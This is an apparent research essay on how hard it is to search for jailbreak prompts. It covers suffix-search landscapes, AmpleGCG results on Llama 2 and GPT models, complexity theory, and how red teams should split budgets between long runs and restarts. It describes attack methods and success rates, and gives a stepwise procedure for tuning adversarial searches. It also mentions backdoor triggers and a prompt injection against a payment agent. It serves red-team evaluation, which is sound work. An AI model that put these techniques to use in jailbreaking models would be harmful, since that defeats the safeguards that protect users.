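Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, scored about 2,000 prompts by how well the open model Llama 3.2 found errors in short statements when given each prompt. A template produced 1,024 of them, one for every combination of ten error types the model could be told to look for. A program produced another 1,000 by repeatedly rewriting prompts and favouring those least like the ones it already had. Hintze measured the distance between prompts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

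For the template prompts, the correlation between scores declined steadily with distance. For the varied prompts, it was low at short distances, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell. Hintze calls the first landscape smooth and the second rugged, and concludes that the landscape depends on how one generates the prompts. This fits the definition of a landscape, because the two sets contain different candidates. The labels are more doubtful, because the plotted correlations for the smooth set reach only about 0.15, while the plot for the rugged set needs a scale that runs to 0.6. Even the closest prompts in the smooth set therefore predicted each other's scores only weakly.

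Hintze then ran random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set, with a limit on the size of each step. Among the template prompts, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise the best accuracy found from 0.458 to 0.61. Among the varied prompts, the best accuracy stayed at 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then rose to 0.54. Hintze takes this as evidence that small steps can't escape local optima, but a local optimum couldn't have trapped these walks, because they moved to a random neighbour whatever its score. The program had also picked the varied prompts to be far apart. No two were closer than 0.102, so a walk with a smaller limit couldn't move, and at least part of the result reflects gaps in the sample.

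Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared three ways of improving prompts automatically and measured the landscapes with a tool from geostatistics, the semivariogram. For the set $P_d$ of all pairs of prompts about a distance $d$ apart, it is half the average squared difference in accuracy:

$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(a_i-a_j)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the accuracy of prompt $i$. The curve is low where nearby prompts perform alike and levels off where their accuracies are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues chose it because their prompts fell into clusters with different average accuracies, which distorts an autocorrelation computed around a single mean. The same distortion may affect an autocorrelation computed from Hintze's varied prompts, whose scores had several separate peaks.

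They fitted a curve in which correlation decays as $e^{-d/a}$. The range $a$ acts as a correlation length, but is measured in embedding distance instead of steps.

| Task | Prompts | Fitted range $a$ | Implied correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.18 |
| Operating everyday apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.19 |
| Classifying financial terms | 96 | 0.663 | 0.64 |

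Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but their formula gives a correlation of 37% at that distance. The formula also leaves out measurement noise, which they fit separately, so the correlation between two measured accuracies would be lower than the last column shows.

They conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict which search method wins, because the formula and app tasks were equally rugged but different methods won on them. This may well be true, but the evidence is weak. On the apps, the winning method led SAGE by 0.6 percentage points, or one task out of 168. On the formulas, SAGE led the other two methods by one percentage point, or two questions out of 200. These are averages over three runs, and margins that small could easily be chance.

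In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) scored every possible prompt instead of sampling them. This was feasible because their models were small predictors of sequences of 0s and 1s, and there were only 65,534 possible prompts of up to 15 symbols. In one experiment, the training data came from two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The aim was to find the prompt that made the model best at predicting flips of the 70% coin. That prompt was all heads, because an all-heads sequence is the strongest evidence against the 20% coin.

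Many other prompts were nearly as good, and their formula for an ideal predictor shows why. After ten heads in a row, the predictor assigns 99.9996% probability to the 70% coin. After seven heads and three tails, it still assigns 99.7%, so its predictions are almost the same. The top of this landscape is so flat that which prompt scores best depends on which test sequences are drawn. Exhaustive search therefore often picked the wrong prompt, and more test data didn't always help. This would matter much less to an attacker, who only needs a prompt that works.

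All three studies used harmless tasks rather than attacks. Accuracy on a harmless task is an average over many questions and may change gradually as the prompt's wording changes, while a safety-trained model may switch from refusing to complying much more abruptly. Hintze, like Zhu and colleagues, also used embedding distance, which can't be converted into a number of token swaps because one swap may barely change a prompt's meaning or may reverse it. Zhu and colleagues sampled only prompts that had at some point been among the two best in a search. This leaves out ordinary failures, including any bad prompts right next to good ones, so the landscape may look smoother than it is. Wenliang and colleagues had no selection problem, but they warn that their binary models can't establish how large language models behave.

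Huang, Zhou and Li tested how poor sampling affects these measures, using an NK landscape with $N=15$ and $K=7$ and all 32,768 scores known. When they deleted half the candidates at random, the measured autocorrelation fell from 0.115 to 0.055. When they sampled mainly around the best candidate, the fitness-distance correlation moved from −0.03 to −0.08. They call the measures robust, which seems too strong for the autocorrelation. Some of its change is probably variation between walks, because adding noise of only 1% of a standard deviation lowered it to 0.097. However, the exact formula gives $\rho(1)=0.47$ for this landscape, four times what they report for the complete data, so their software probably computes something other than the one-step correlation. Readings from different tools aren't comparable until both tools have been checked on a landscape with a known answer.

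### Does a rugged landscape make a model safe?

Ruggedness describes only how well one score guides one kind of step. An attacker who uses a different score or step searches a different landscape, so a developer who finds a rugged landscape can't assume that attackers would struggle too. Ruggedness also doesn't measure how many attacks there are.

The number of random draws needed to find an attack depends on how common attacks are, not on how rugged the landscape is. Suppose that scores were completely random, which is as rugged as a landscape can be. If 1% of suffixes were attacks, a tester who ignored the scores and drew 459 suffixes at random would have a 99% chance of finding one. If one suffix in a million were an attack, the landscape would be just as rugged, but the same chance would take 4.6 million draws, about 10,000 times as many. Plain resampling makes no use of the landscape,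 yet it worked on most of the requests to Llama 2 7B Chat.

Attacks in such a landscape may even be connected. For randomly placed solutions, Jain and Krug give $1/((q-1)N)$ as the share at which neighbouring solutions begin to form a web across the whole space. For 20 tokens, this is about 1.6 in a million. Above that share, someone who has found one attack could often change it token by token into a very different one, with every version along the way also working. Blocking only the known string would then achieve very little.

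Biologists have found real landscapes that are rugged but easy to search. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* covers 17,765 variants of the DNA sites where the bacterial protein TetR binds. Of these, 2,092 are peaks, and 58 of those peaks are stronger than the natural sequence. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* reports mutations that made an antibody's landscape more rugged and its best variant easier to reach. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* gives the clearest evidence that plentiful solutions help. In its simulations of RNA evolution, populations reached the highest peak more often when that peak covered a larger share of all sequences.

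Smooth landscapes, for their part, can defeat a search. Jain and Krug discuss a family in which the score depends only on the distance $d$ from one particular string:

$$w(d) = a\left(1-\frac{2d}{N}\right) + \frac{b}{2}\left(1-\frac{2d}{N}\right)^2.$$

With $N=20$, $a=0.1$ and $b=1$, the particular string scores 0.6, the best possible. Scores fall gently as the distance $d$ from it increases to 11, then rise to 0.4 at $d=20$, where every position differs. For binary strings, about a third of random starts lead uphill to the lower peak, even though a tester would probably take the one-step autocorrelation of about 0.83 and the fitness-distance correlation of −0.54 as signs of an easy search.

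The problem is much worse with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. More than 99.9% of random starts match the best string in no position, so they score 0.4. No single-token change from there raises the score. A search that accepts only improvements would therefore never take a step, and its null result would not be evidence about whether a higher-scoring string exists.

### Taking the measurements

A red team can measure its search landscape with far fewer resources than a campaign takes. The measurements below can show what kind of search the team has been running and what to change, but they don't estimate how many attacks exist.

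1. **Fix the landscape.** Write down the request, the allowed candidates, the step that the attack method takes and the graded score that steers it. Score a few dozen candidates ten times each. If most of the variance turns out to be noise, average several replies per candidate before measuring anything else.

2. **Check the code on an NK landscape.** For binary strings with $N=20$ and $K=1$, a long walk should give a one-step correlation of about 0.87. This is a little below the 0.9 from the formula, which averages over all the landscapes that the model can generate. Within a single landscape each contribution has only four possible values, and a new one tends to fall on the other side of their mean.

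3. **Walk at random.** Twenty walks of 200 steps take 4,000 scores, less than 2% of the standard suffix-search budget. Start half of them from random candidates and half from places where earlier searches stalled. If the two halves disagree, rely on the half that starts where the search spends its time. A correlation length of a step or less, after correcting for noise, means that the score barely guides the search. The team should then treat the campaign as little better than random sampling, and try another score or another kind of step before paying for longer runs. If the correlation length is closer to ten steps, each score also gives information about nearby candidates that nobody tried, and small steps make sense.

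4. **Count the flat steps.** If most moves leave the score unchanged, a search that insists on improvement will stall even where a path exists. Let it accept equal scores, or find a finer score.

5. **Check the direction wherever an attack is known.** Measure the fitness-distance correlation around that attack, using the attack method's own steps as the distance. A value near zero or above it suggests that the score doesn't lead towards attacks. The team should then change the score, and give little weight to null results obtained with the old one.

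6. **Map where the searches end.** Run the local search from 50 random starts and record each final candidate and its score. Then change a few tokens in each and search again. If nearly all the runs end in the same few places, more starts will mostly repeat old work, and a different attack method is a better use of the money. If they end in 50 different places with widely varying scores, the campaign has seen only a small sample of the peaks, and more starts may well find higher ones. If the best endings lie close together, search around them first.

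## Why a search can fail when an attack exists

The best evidence that a search missed an attack is another search that finds one. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) ran the standard 2023 suffix search on 200 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with up to 1,000 steps for each, and found no attack for 73 of them. The paper's own method, which first solves a series of easier versions of the problem, failed on only one of the 200, so an attack existed for at least 72 of those 73 requests. On Llama 3 8B, the same comparison shows that an attack existed for at least 35 of the 82 requests on which the standard search failed. Both counts rely on an automated judge, but it would have to mistake a great many failed attacks for successful ones to explain gaps of this size.

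### A stalled run may not be at a local optimum

When the score of a 20-token suffix stops improving, the search may not have reached a local optimum. It has tried some of the suffix's 639,980 neighbours and found none better, but checking them all would take as much computation as two and a half standard runs.

A search can stall for a long time even when better neighbours exist. Suppose five of the 639,980 neighbours would improve the score. A step that tries 512 neighbours at random has a 0.4% chance of including one of the five, so the search would take about 250 steps on average to find one, which is half the standard run.

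Wang and colleagues concluded that the gradient, which is meant to improve these odds, is only marginally better than random choice. For 20 requests and four positions in each suffix, they tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the true ranking of the replacements with the gradient's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, while a random ranking scored about 0.50. In image attacks, the same measure typically exceeds 0.90.

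This is probably too harsh. A random ranking would score 0.50 only if the measure gave nearly equal weight to the whole list, but the search uses only the top. On such a measure, I calculate that a gradient that ranked the best 256 of 32,000 tokens perfectly and ordered the rest at random would score only about 0.535.

The success rates are a better guide. A step that uses the gradient takes 85% longer than a random one, so 500 guided steps take about as long as 900 random ones. On Llama 2, 500 guided steps succeeded on 53.5% of the requests, while 1,000 random steps succeeded on 37.5%. On Llama 3, the guided steps succeeded on 44.5% and the random steps on 47%. The gradient was clearly worth the extra time on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3, so a tester can't assume that the neighbours a search tried were the best available.

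### The score can rank failures above successes

The standard search's stand-in for harm is a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to open its reply with a chosen agreeable phrase. If the prompt is $x$ and the phrase consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) showed that this loss can be a poor guide to whether a suffix works. Liao and Sun ran the search on 30 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. The suffix with the lowest loss, which the search normally keeps, worked for 6 of the 30. When they tested every suffix the search had scored, 23 of the requests had at least one that worked. For 17 requests, then, the search had scored a working suffix and discarded it. These 23 requests had about 12,300 different successful suffixes each, or roughly one in twenty of the strings scored. A lower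 loss did make success more likely, but many of the successful suffixes had a higher loss than the one the search kept.

Liao and Sun traced the low-loss failures to the first token of the reply. Each term in the sum is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier part of the phrase, so a suffix can do well on the later tokens even if the model would almost never get that far. For a ten-token phrase, suffix A might give the first token a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%, for a loss of 3.1. Suffix B might give the first token a probability of 60% and each of the others 70%, for a loss of 3.7. The search selects A because its loss is lower, although B makes the model much more likely to start its reply with the agreeable first token, after which it could comply in different words.

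Some of the 23 successes may be false alarms. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that the classifier Liao and Sun had used often counted harmless replies as successes. In a related test, requiring a second, stricter judge to agree lowered the success rate from 93% to 81%. A correction of that size would still leave far more than 6 successes in 30.

The loss can also be low when the output is harmless. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to lower the loss and found that the models often overfitted. An overfitted model is likely to produce the opening phrase and little else, which a judge may reject. A search could therefore minimise the loss perfectly and still fail to find an attack.

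Scoring whole replies, as OpenAI did to train GPT-Red, would fit the goal better, but it takes more compute. And if the verdict is only yes or no, every attempt before the first success gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search until then.

### What NP-hardness says about prompts

These failures are specific to particular methods and scores. Complexity theory addresses whether any fast method could avoid them. A method is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, which is one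 at least as hard as every problem in NP.

A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Wang and colleagues prove that finding inputs for a general model is NP-hard by showing that a two-layer network can represent any such list. One way to build the network is to write true as 1 and false as 0, and give each clause a unit. For the clause above, the unit would compute

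$$\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3),$$

which is 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds up the units and so counts the broken clauses. An input that brings the total down to 0 exists only if the clauses have a solution, so a fast method for finding such inputs in every network would also solve 3-SAT.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The problem is to decide whether a prompt of limited length can bring a given transformer's loss on a set of questions and answers below a threshold. They show that this is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. It remains NP-complete with a single question and answer, and when the model always picks its most likely next token.

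NP-completeness also suggests that attacks may be easier to confirm than to rule out. Anyone can check a working attack by running the model on it, but there may be no comparably short proof that a model has no attacks. Programs called verifiers try to prove that no input in a stated set makes a network misbehave. A verifier that was fast and correct for every network could also solve 3-SAT, because it could tell whether the count of broken clauses ever reaches 0.

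Both theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs construct networks around difficult 3-SAT problems, and nobody trains a language model that way. The theorems also describe how the work grows as models and prompts get larger, so they can't tell us how much work it takes to find a 20-token suffix for one existing model. Finally, they apply to reaching a particular target, whereas an attacker can often accept any of a huge number of harmful replies.

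### When even a local optimum is out of reach

A red team might hope to find a local optimum rather than the best suffix. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial-time local search", to study how hard local optima are to find. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can, in polynomial time, produce a starting candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none.

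A problem called FLIP is provably among the hardest in the class PLS. Its input is a circuit that turns a string of bits into a number, and the task is to find a string for which changing any single bit won't lower the number. If we replace the bits with tokens and the circuit with a language model and its loss, we get something very like suffix search. A fast method for FLIP would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that complexity theorists widely believe no such method exists.

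A search can keep improving for an extremely long time. Johnson and colleagues give an example based on satisfiability. They read each assignment of $n$ variables as a binary number whose only neighbour is the number one below it. The cost of an assignment is the number itself, or 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula. A search for the lowest cost starts at $2^n-1$ and counts down, improving at every step, until it meets a satisfying assignment or reaches 0. With 30 variables this can take over a billion steps. If the search were stopped after 500 steps without a solution, it would still have been improving, so a local optimum would not explain the failure.

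That example has a shortcut, which is to go straight to 0, because 0 is always a local optimum. PLS-completeness means that a general shortcut is unlikely. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) adds that some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. From those points, a method that takes only improving steps would be slow, even if someone found a fast method that reached a peak another way.

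Real searches may be much easier. Johnson and colleagues note that in every reported study of the methods they discuss, local search reached local optima in reasonable time. They also prove that no PLS problem is NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check), which most researchers doubt. And a search must finish in polynomial time if its score can take only polynomially many values. But a polynomial bound can still far exceed a red team's budget. With 1,000 possible values, the search can improve at most 999 times, but if each improvement required checking all 639,980 neighbours, the total would be about 640 million scores, or 2,500 standard budgets.

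### Why "no free lunch" says little here

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that whatever a search method gains on one class of problems, it loses on another, which seems to make the choice of method pointless.

An example with three candidates shows why. Each candidate either is an attack or isn't, so there are eight possible combinations. Whatever order a method tries the candidates in, and however it uses the results, it finds an attack on the first try in four of the eight combinations, within two tries in six, and within three in seven. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the results so far carry no information about the remaining candidates.

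Language models do not divide suffixes into attacks and failures at random. There are about $2^{1.3\times10^{90}}$ ways to divide the 20-token suffixes, but a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights can take at most $2^{1.1\times10^{11}}$ forms, so such models can produce only a tiny fraction of those divisions. The divisions they produce have structure, because a model reuses the same weights for every prompt. In measurements on harmless prompts, Hintze and Zhu et al. both found that similar prompts tend to score alike to some degree, a tendency absent from the theorem's average over all problems.

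A method's success on one model may not predict its success on another. Wang and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten prompts. After 1,000 steps it had succeeded on 61.5% of the requests to Llama 2, nearly as many as the standard suffix search. On Llama 3 it succeeded on 19.5%, compared with 59% for the suffix search. A team that had picked AutoDAN for its record on Llama 2 would have greatly overestimated Llama 3's robustness.

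### Gaps between solutions

Worst-case theorems don't explain why so many randomly generated problems are also hard. In a club of $N$ members where each pair has a 50% chance of knowing each other, the largest group who all know one another has about $2\log_2 N$ people. A simple method finds a group half that size. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) recounts that Richard Karp asked in 1976 for a fast method that does better, and that nobody had found one.

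Physicists first looked for an explanation in the way solutions form clusters. According to *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025), clustering offered only a hypothesis about hardness, whereas a related condition, the overlap gap property, provably blocks whole classes of algorithms. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart. In symbols, there are distances $\nu_1<\nu_2$ such that every pair $\sigma,\tau$ of near-optimal solutions satisfies

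$$d(\sigma,\tau)\le\nu_1 \quad\text{or}\quad d(\sigma,\tau)\ge\nu_2.$$

Stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the problem changes slightly, fail when this property holds. Suppose we turn one random problem into an unrelated one through many small changes and run the algorithm after each. Its answers move in small steps, so if the first and last are far apart, some answer in between must lie at a middle distance from the first. When the gap holds across the whole series of problems, no good solution exists at that distance, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of them.

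These proofs don't apply directly to suffix search, because they need a precise random model of the problem and we don't have one for trained language models. The search is probably not stable either, since a tiny change in the weights could make it choose a different token early on and end with a very different suffix.

A recent result about a different search problem suggests a question to ask about prompt attacks. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the binary perceptron, the problem of finding a string of $N$ plus and minus ones that meets a set of random constraints. Almost all solutions are thought to be isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution is a fixed fraction of $N$ sign flips away. Gong and colleagues prove that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution at most about 84% of the time. That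 limit alone would matter little to a red team, but they also prove that a stable algorithm which almost always finds some solution almost never finds an isolated one. Such algorithms succeed by finding rare solutions that have many others nearby.

The attacks in Liao and Sun's experiment also had close neighbours. Each broken request yielded about 12,300 successful suffixes over 1,000 steps, so at least one step must have produced 13 or more. All the candidates in a step are one-token changes to the same suffix, so any two of those 13 differed in at most two tokens. Isolated attacks might exist as well, perhaps many more of them, but we would learn little about them from this kind of search.

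An attack can be fragile without being isolated. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a suffix $k$-unstable if changing $k$ or more of its characters makes the attack fail. Even if most changes to a suffix break the attack, a few could leave it working, and those few would be enough to connect it to other attacks.

### A hidden solution that local search misses

The worst case for a red team is an attack that exists but that its search will almost certainly miss. The planted clique problem lets mathematicians study this situation exactly. They take the random club and secretly make $k$ of its members all know one another. The task is to find those $k$ members.

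Suppose the club has a million members and the planted group has 50,000. An ordinary member knows about 500,000 people, give or take 500. A member of the planted group knows about 525,000, so picking the 50,000 members who know the most people finds the group.

*Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (Chen, Mossel and Zadik, 2022) proves that a natural local search fails even on planted groups this easy to see. The search builds a group in which everyone knows everyone else, adding or removing one person at a time and sometimes accepting a smaller group. For planted groups of size $N^\alpha$, with any $\alpha$ below 1, the time it needs grows faster than any polynomial in $N$.

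The search fails because the score rises by one whether the person added is a planted member or an outsider. In the club of a million, 95% of the people are outsiders, so the first few to join will mostly be outsiders. Once ten have joined, about 49 planted members know all ten, but so do about 930 other people. At around 20 people, hardly anyone is left who knows everyone who has joined, and the search stalls without having located the planted group.

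Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu (2023), in *Finding planted cliques using gradient descent*, fixed this by allowing groups in which some people don't know each other, at a penalty. For a group $U$ with $E$ pairs who know each other and $M$ pairs who don't, their search lowers

$$H(U) = -E + \gamma M,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. If the search starts with nobody in the group, it still fails. If it starts with the whole club, it first removes the people with the fewest acquaintances, who are mostly outsiders, and it ends at the planted group in about $N+2k$ steps, provided that $\gamma$ is above 3 and $k$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{N}$. The score and the allowed moves are the same in both cases. A null result from many runs that all begin in the same place may therefore reflect the starting point more than the target, which is one reason to vary it when restarting.

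### Attackers can avoid the hard search

A model isn't necessarily safe just because attacks on it are hard to search for. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the failure of one family of algorithms as strong evidence that a problem is fundamentally hard. Even a proof of hardness usually covers only a class of methods.

Li and Schramm (2024) show in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the overlap gap property, although students learn fast algorithms for it in introductory courses. The earlier known exception was a puzzle in which each constraint sets whether the sum of several bits is odd or even. It also has the property, but ordinary algebra solves it quickly. In both cases, someone who recognises the structure of the problem can avoid the obstacle.

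Attackers can also learn from what others have found, which can make it easy to find attacks that a search from scratch missed. Liao and Sun trained a language model on successful suffixes and tested it on 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. They deliberately included 56 requests for which the suffix search had found nothing, even when they tested every candidate. With about 200 attempts per request, the trained model found working suffixes for 99 of the 100 requests, including at least 55 of the 56. Kumar and colleagues later used an improved version with 400 attempts per request and counted a success only when two judges agreed. They succeeded on 97 of the same 100 requests, including at least 53 of the 56.

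Known attacks don't always transfer to other models. Kumar and colleagues found that the original generator, using suffixes learned from open models, succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 6% of the time on GPT-4. Still, an attacker needs only one source that works, and can copy a published attack without searching.

### Hard cases don't make testing useless

A practical test can be informative even if finding attacks is NP-hard, because a method with a terrible worst-case guarantee can still do well on the cases people actually meet. In Gamarnik's club problem, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to come within a factor of $N^{0.9}$ of the largest group in every possible club. In random clubs, though, a very simple method comes within a factor of about two.

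For language models, experiments are a better guide than theorems to the typical difficulty of a search. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) uses the physics of particles crossing barriers to model repeated sampling of randomly altered requests. Each request $b$ has an effective barrier $E_b$, and a single attempt succeeds with average probability $e^{-E_b}$. The barriers follow a bell curve across requests, with a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76 for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

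By these figures, an attempt at a middling request succeeds 1.2% of the time, so 100 attempts have about a 71% chance of at least one success. For a request two standard deviations harder, the chance is less than 4%. How well a campaign tests for attacks can therefore vary greatly between requests. This spread in difficulty is more informative than the average, which depends partly on the set-up because Biroli adjusted the strength of the random alterations to give success rates of a few per cent. A good fit doesn't prove that physical barriers exist inside the model, and Biroli says the framework doesn't cover searches that build on earlier results.

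### When hardness does protect

Comparing language models with cryptography, which relies on hard searches, shows what such protection requires. An encryption system draws a new random key for each user, so it needs a problem that is hard for nearly all random keys. Proving that the worst cases are hard would not be enough, because most keys could still be easy to break. For some problems, mathematicians can link random cases to the worst ones. Gamarnik cites a 1996 result on finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It showed that a fast method for suitable random cases would yield a fast method for the worst cases too. Anyone who could break typical keys would therefore also have solved a problem that researchers had failed to solve for years, although the result doesn't prove that the worst cases are hard.

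The difficulty of prompt search offers no guarantee comparable to a cipher's. Yu and colleagues' theorem proves that some transformers are hard to search, but it gives no reason to think that a safety-trained model is one of them. The losses that attackers use also provide an unreliable signal of partial progress, while a well-designed cipher gives no sign that a guessed key is nearly right. Stealing one user's key doesn't expose other users' keys, but one successful prompt may work for everyone who uses the same model.

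Computational hardness can even help the attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptographic tools to construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Someone who could tamper with a model's training might likewise make it misbehave only when it sees one secret string of 20 random tokens. If the scores did not guide the search toward that string, a standard search would have about a $2\times10^{-85}$ chance of finding it, so a null result would provide essentially no evidence that the string didn't exist.

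Hardness can give real protection when a developer places it outside the language model. Suppose an AI agent can prepare payments, but separate software carries them out only with the user's cryptographic signature. A prompt injection may persuade the agent to request a payment to a thief, but it cannot forge the signature. The protection then depends on keeping the key away from the agent and on the user reading what they sign.

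## Dividing a fixed budget between long runs and restarts

A red team with a budget of 500 search steps per request can make one long run, ten runs of 50 steps, or anything in between. If starting a run takes no extra compute, these options all use the same amount, but their chances of finding an attack can be very different.

Suppose one start in ten lies in a good basin, where the search finds an attack within 50 steps, and searches from the other nine never find one. One run of 500 steps then succeeds 10% of the time, while ten runs of 50 steps have a $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$ chance of at least one success. If every success instead needs 400 steps, the long run can still succeed, but no number of 50-step runs can.

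### The run-time distribution

The two cases differ in their run-time distribution, the share $F(t)$ of runs that have succeeded by step $t$. With a budget of $B$ steps and independent runs of length $t$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)^{\lfloor B/t\rfloor}.$$

The curve also shows whether to abandon a run that has not succeeded by step $t$. If the run continues for another $s$ steps, its chance of success in that time is

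$$\frac{F(t+s)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

while a fresh run of $s$ steps has a chance of $F(s)$. In the first case above, a run that has failed for 50 steps has no chance left and a fresh one has a 10% chance. In the second case, a run that has reached step 300 may be 100 steps from success, and restarting throws that progress away.

A memoryless search falls between these extremes because the two chances are always equal. Hoos and Stützle (2013) found in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* that several good local searches for satisfiability problems behave roughly this way. Their curves follow $F(t)=1-2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is the median run time. Ten runs of 50 steps all fail with probability $2^{-500/m}$, the same as one run of 500 steps, so it doesn't matter how the tester divides the budget.

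Hoos and Stützle also show a search whose success rate levels off at about 9% because most runs get stuck permanently. Restarting it about every 57 steps gives it a median run time of 744 steps, making it about 24% faster than another search that never gets stuck. Based on that median, 500 steps with restarts would succeed roughly 35% of the time, compared with at most 9% for a single long run.

To measure the curve, a tester runs the search many times on one problem, with a high step limit, and records when each run succeeds. The tester can then work out the best run length from the records. This only works where success is possible, such as on a less protected version of the model. If every run fails, the measured curve is zero at every step and can't be used to choose a run length.

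An estimate of $F(50)$ from a small number of runs can be very uncertain. If 2 of 20 runs succeed within 50 steps, the 95% confidence interval for $F(50)$ is about 1% to 32%, so the chance that at least one of ten such runs succeeds could be anywhere from 12% to 98%. With 20 successes in 200 runs, the range for that chance narrows to 47–80%.

Pooling runs from different requests provides more data but can be badly misleading. Suppose a tester makes one short run on each of ten requests and gets one success. Every request may have a 10% chance per run, in which case ten runs on each would break about 65% of the requests. But one request could also be easy and the other nine out of reach, in which case ten runs on each would still break only one. Hoos and Stützle found a similar problem when they averaged the curves for 100 satisfiability problems. Judging by the average, it was best to restart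 after about 750 steps, although restarts made essentially no difference on any single problem. A restart schedule chosen from the average favours easy problems over hard ones.

A red team with many requests may still want to use a single restart schedule for all of them. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose one schedule for a set of problems. A red team that uses one schedule should check the results on its hardest requests separately.

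### Heavy tails

The largest gains from restarts come from a different kind of search, in which a program builds a solution piece by piece and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied such programs in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. One of their problems was to complete a partly filled grid so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. They ran the same randomised program on the same grid 10,000 times. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks.

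Gomes and colleagues modelled such run times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that a run lasts longer than $x$ steps falls only as a power of $x$:

$$P(X>x)\approx C\,x^{-\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2.$$

If $\alpha=0.5$, a run that has lasted $x$ steps has a 71% chance of lasting to $2x$, whether $x$ is 100 or 100,000. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average run time is infinite. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the very long runs occur when the search makes a bad choice early on and then explores an enormous region that contains no solution.

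Restarting cuts these runs short. On a larger grid, a single run limited to 300 backtracks failed about 70% of the time. Restarting after every 4 backtracks lowered the failure rate to about 0.01%. With 75 short runs in the same budget, that implies each one succeeded about 12% of the time.

The length of the runs still matters a great deal, as their results on a problem of planning deliveries show:

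| Backtracks before restarting | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

Here, stopping runs too early was much worse than stopping them too late. Runs a quarter of the best length needed 79 times the budget of runs at the best length, while runs about 16 times the best length needed 7 times the budget.

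Suffix search is a local search, though, and Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail when they tried a local search on the same delivery problem. However, *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021), a local search study that used 80 years of processor time, conjectures that run times for one family of solvers do have long tails, and proves that restarts help whenever they do. But the gain may be small. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), well-timed restarts made one local search solver only about 1.39 times faster on average. A red team has no good reason to expect a thousandfold improvement just because restarts greatly sped up backtracking programs.

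Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, shows that restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean. A run stopped at the median succeeds half the time, so restarting there takes two runs on average, for an expected total of at most twice the median. If the median is 100 steps and the mean is 400, restarting at the median at least halves the expected number of steps. Restarts can also help when a search doesn't meet this condition. Lorenz warns that a badly chosen restart time can be much worse than never restarting.

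### When nobody knows the curve

If a tester knows the curve and can keep going until the search succeeds, the best plan is to make every run the same length. After a failed run, the tester faces the same problem as before, so the best length for the first run is also the best for the next.

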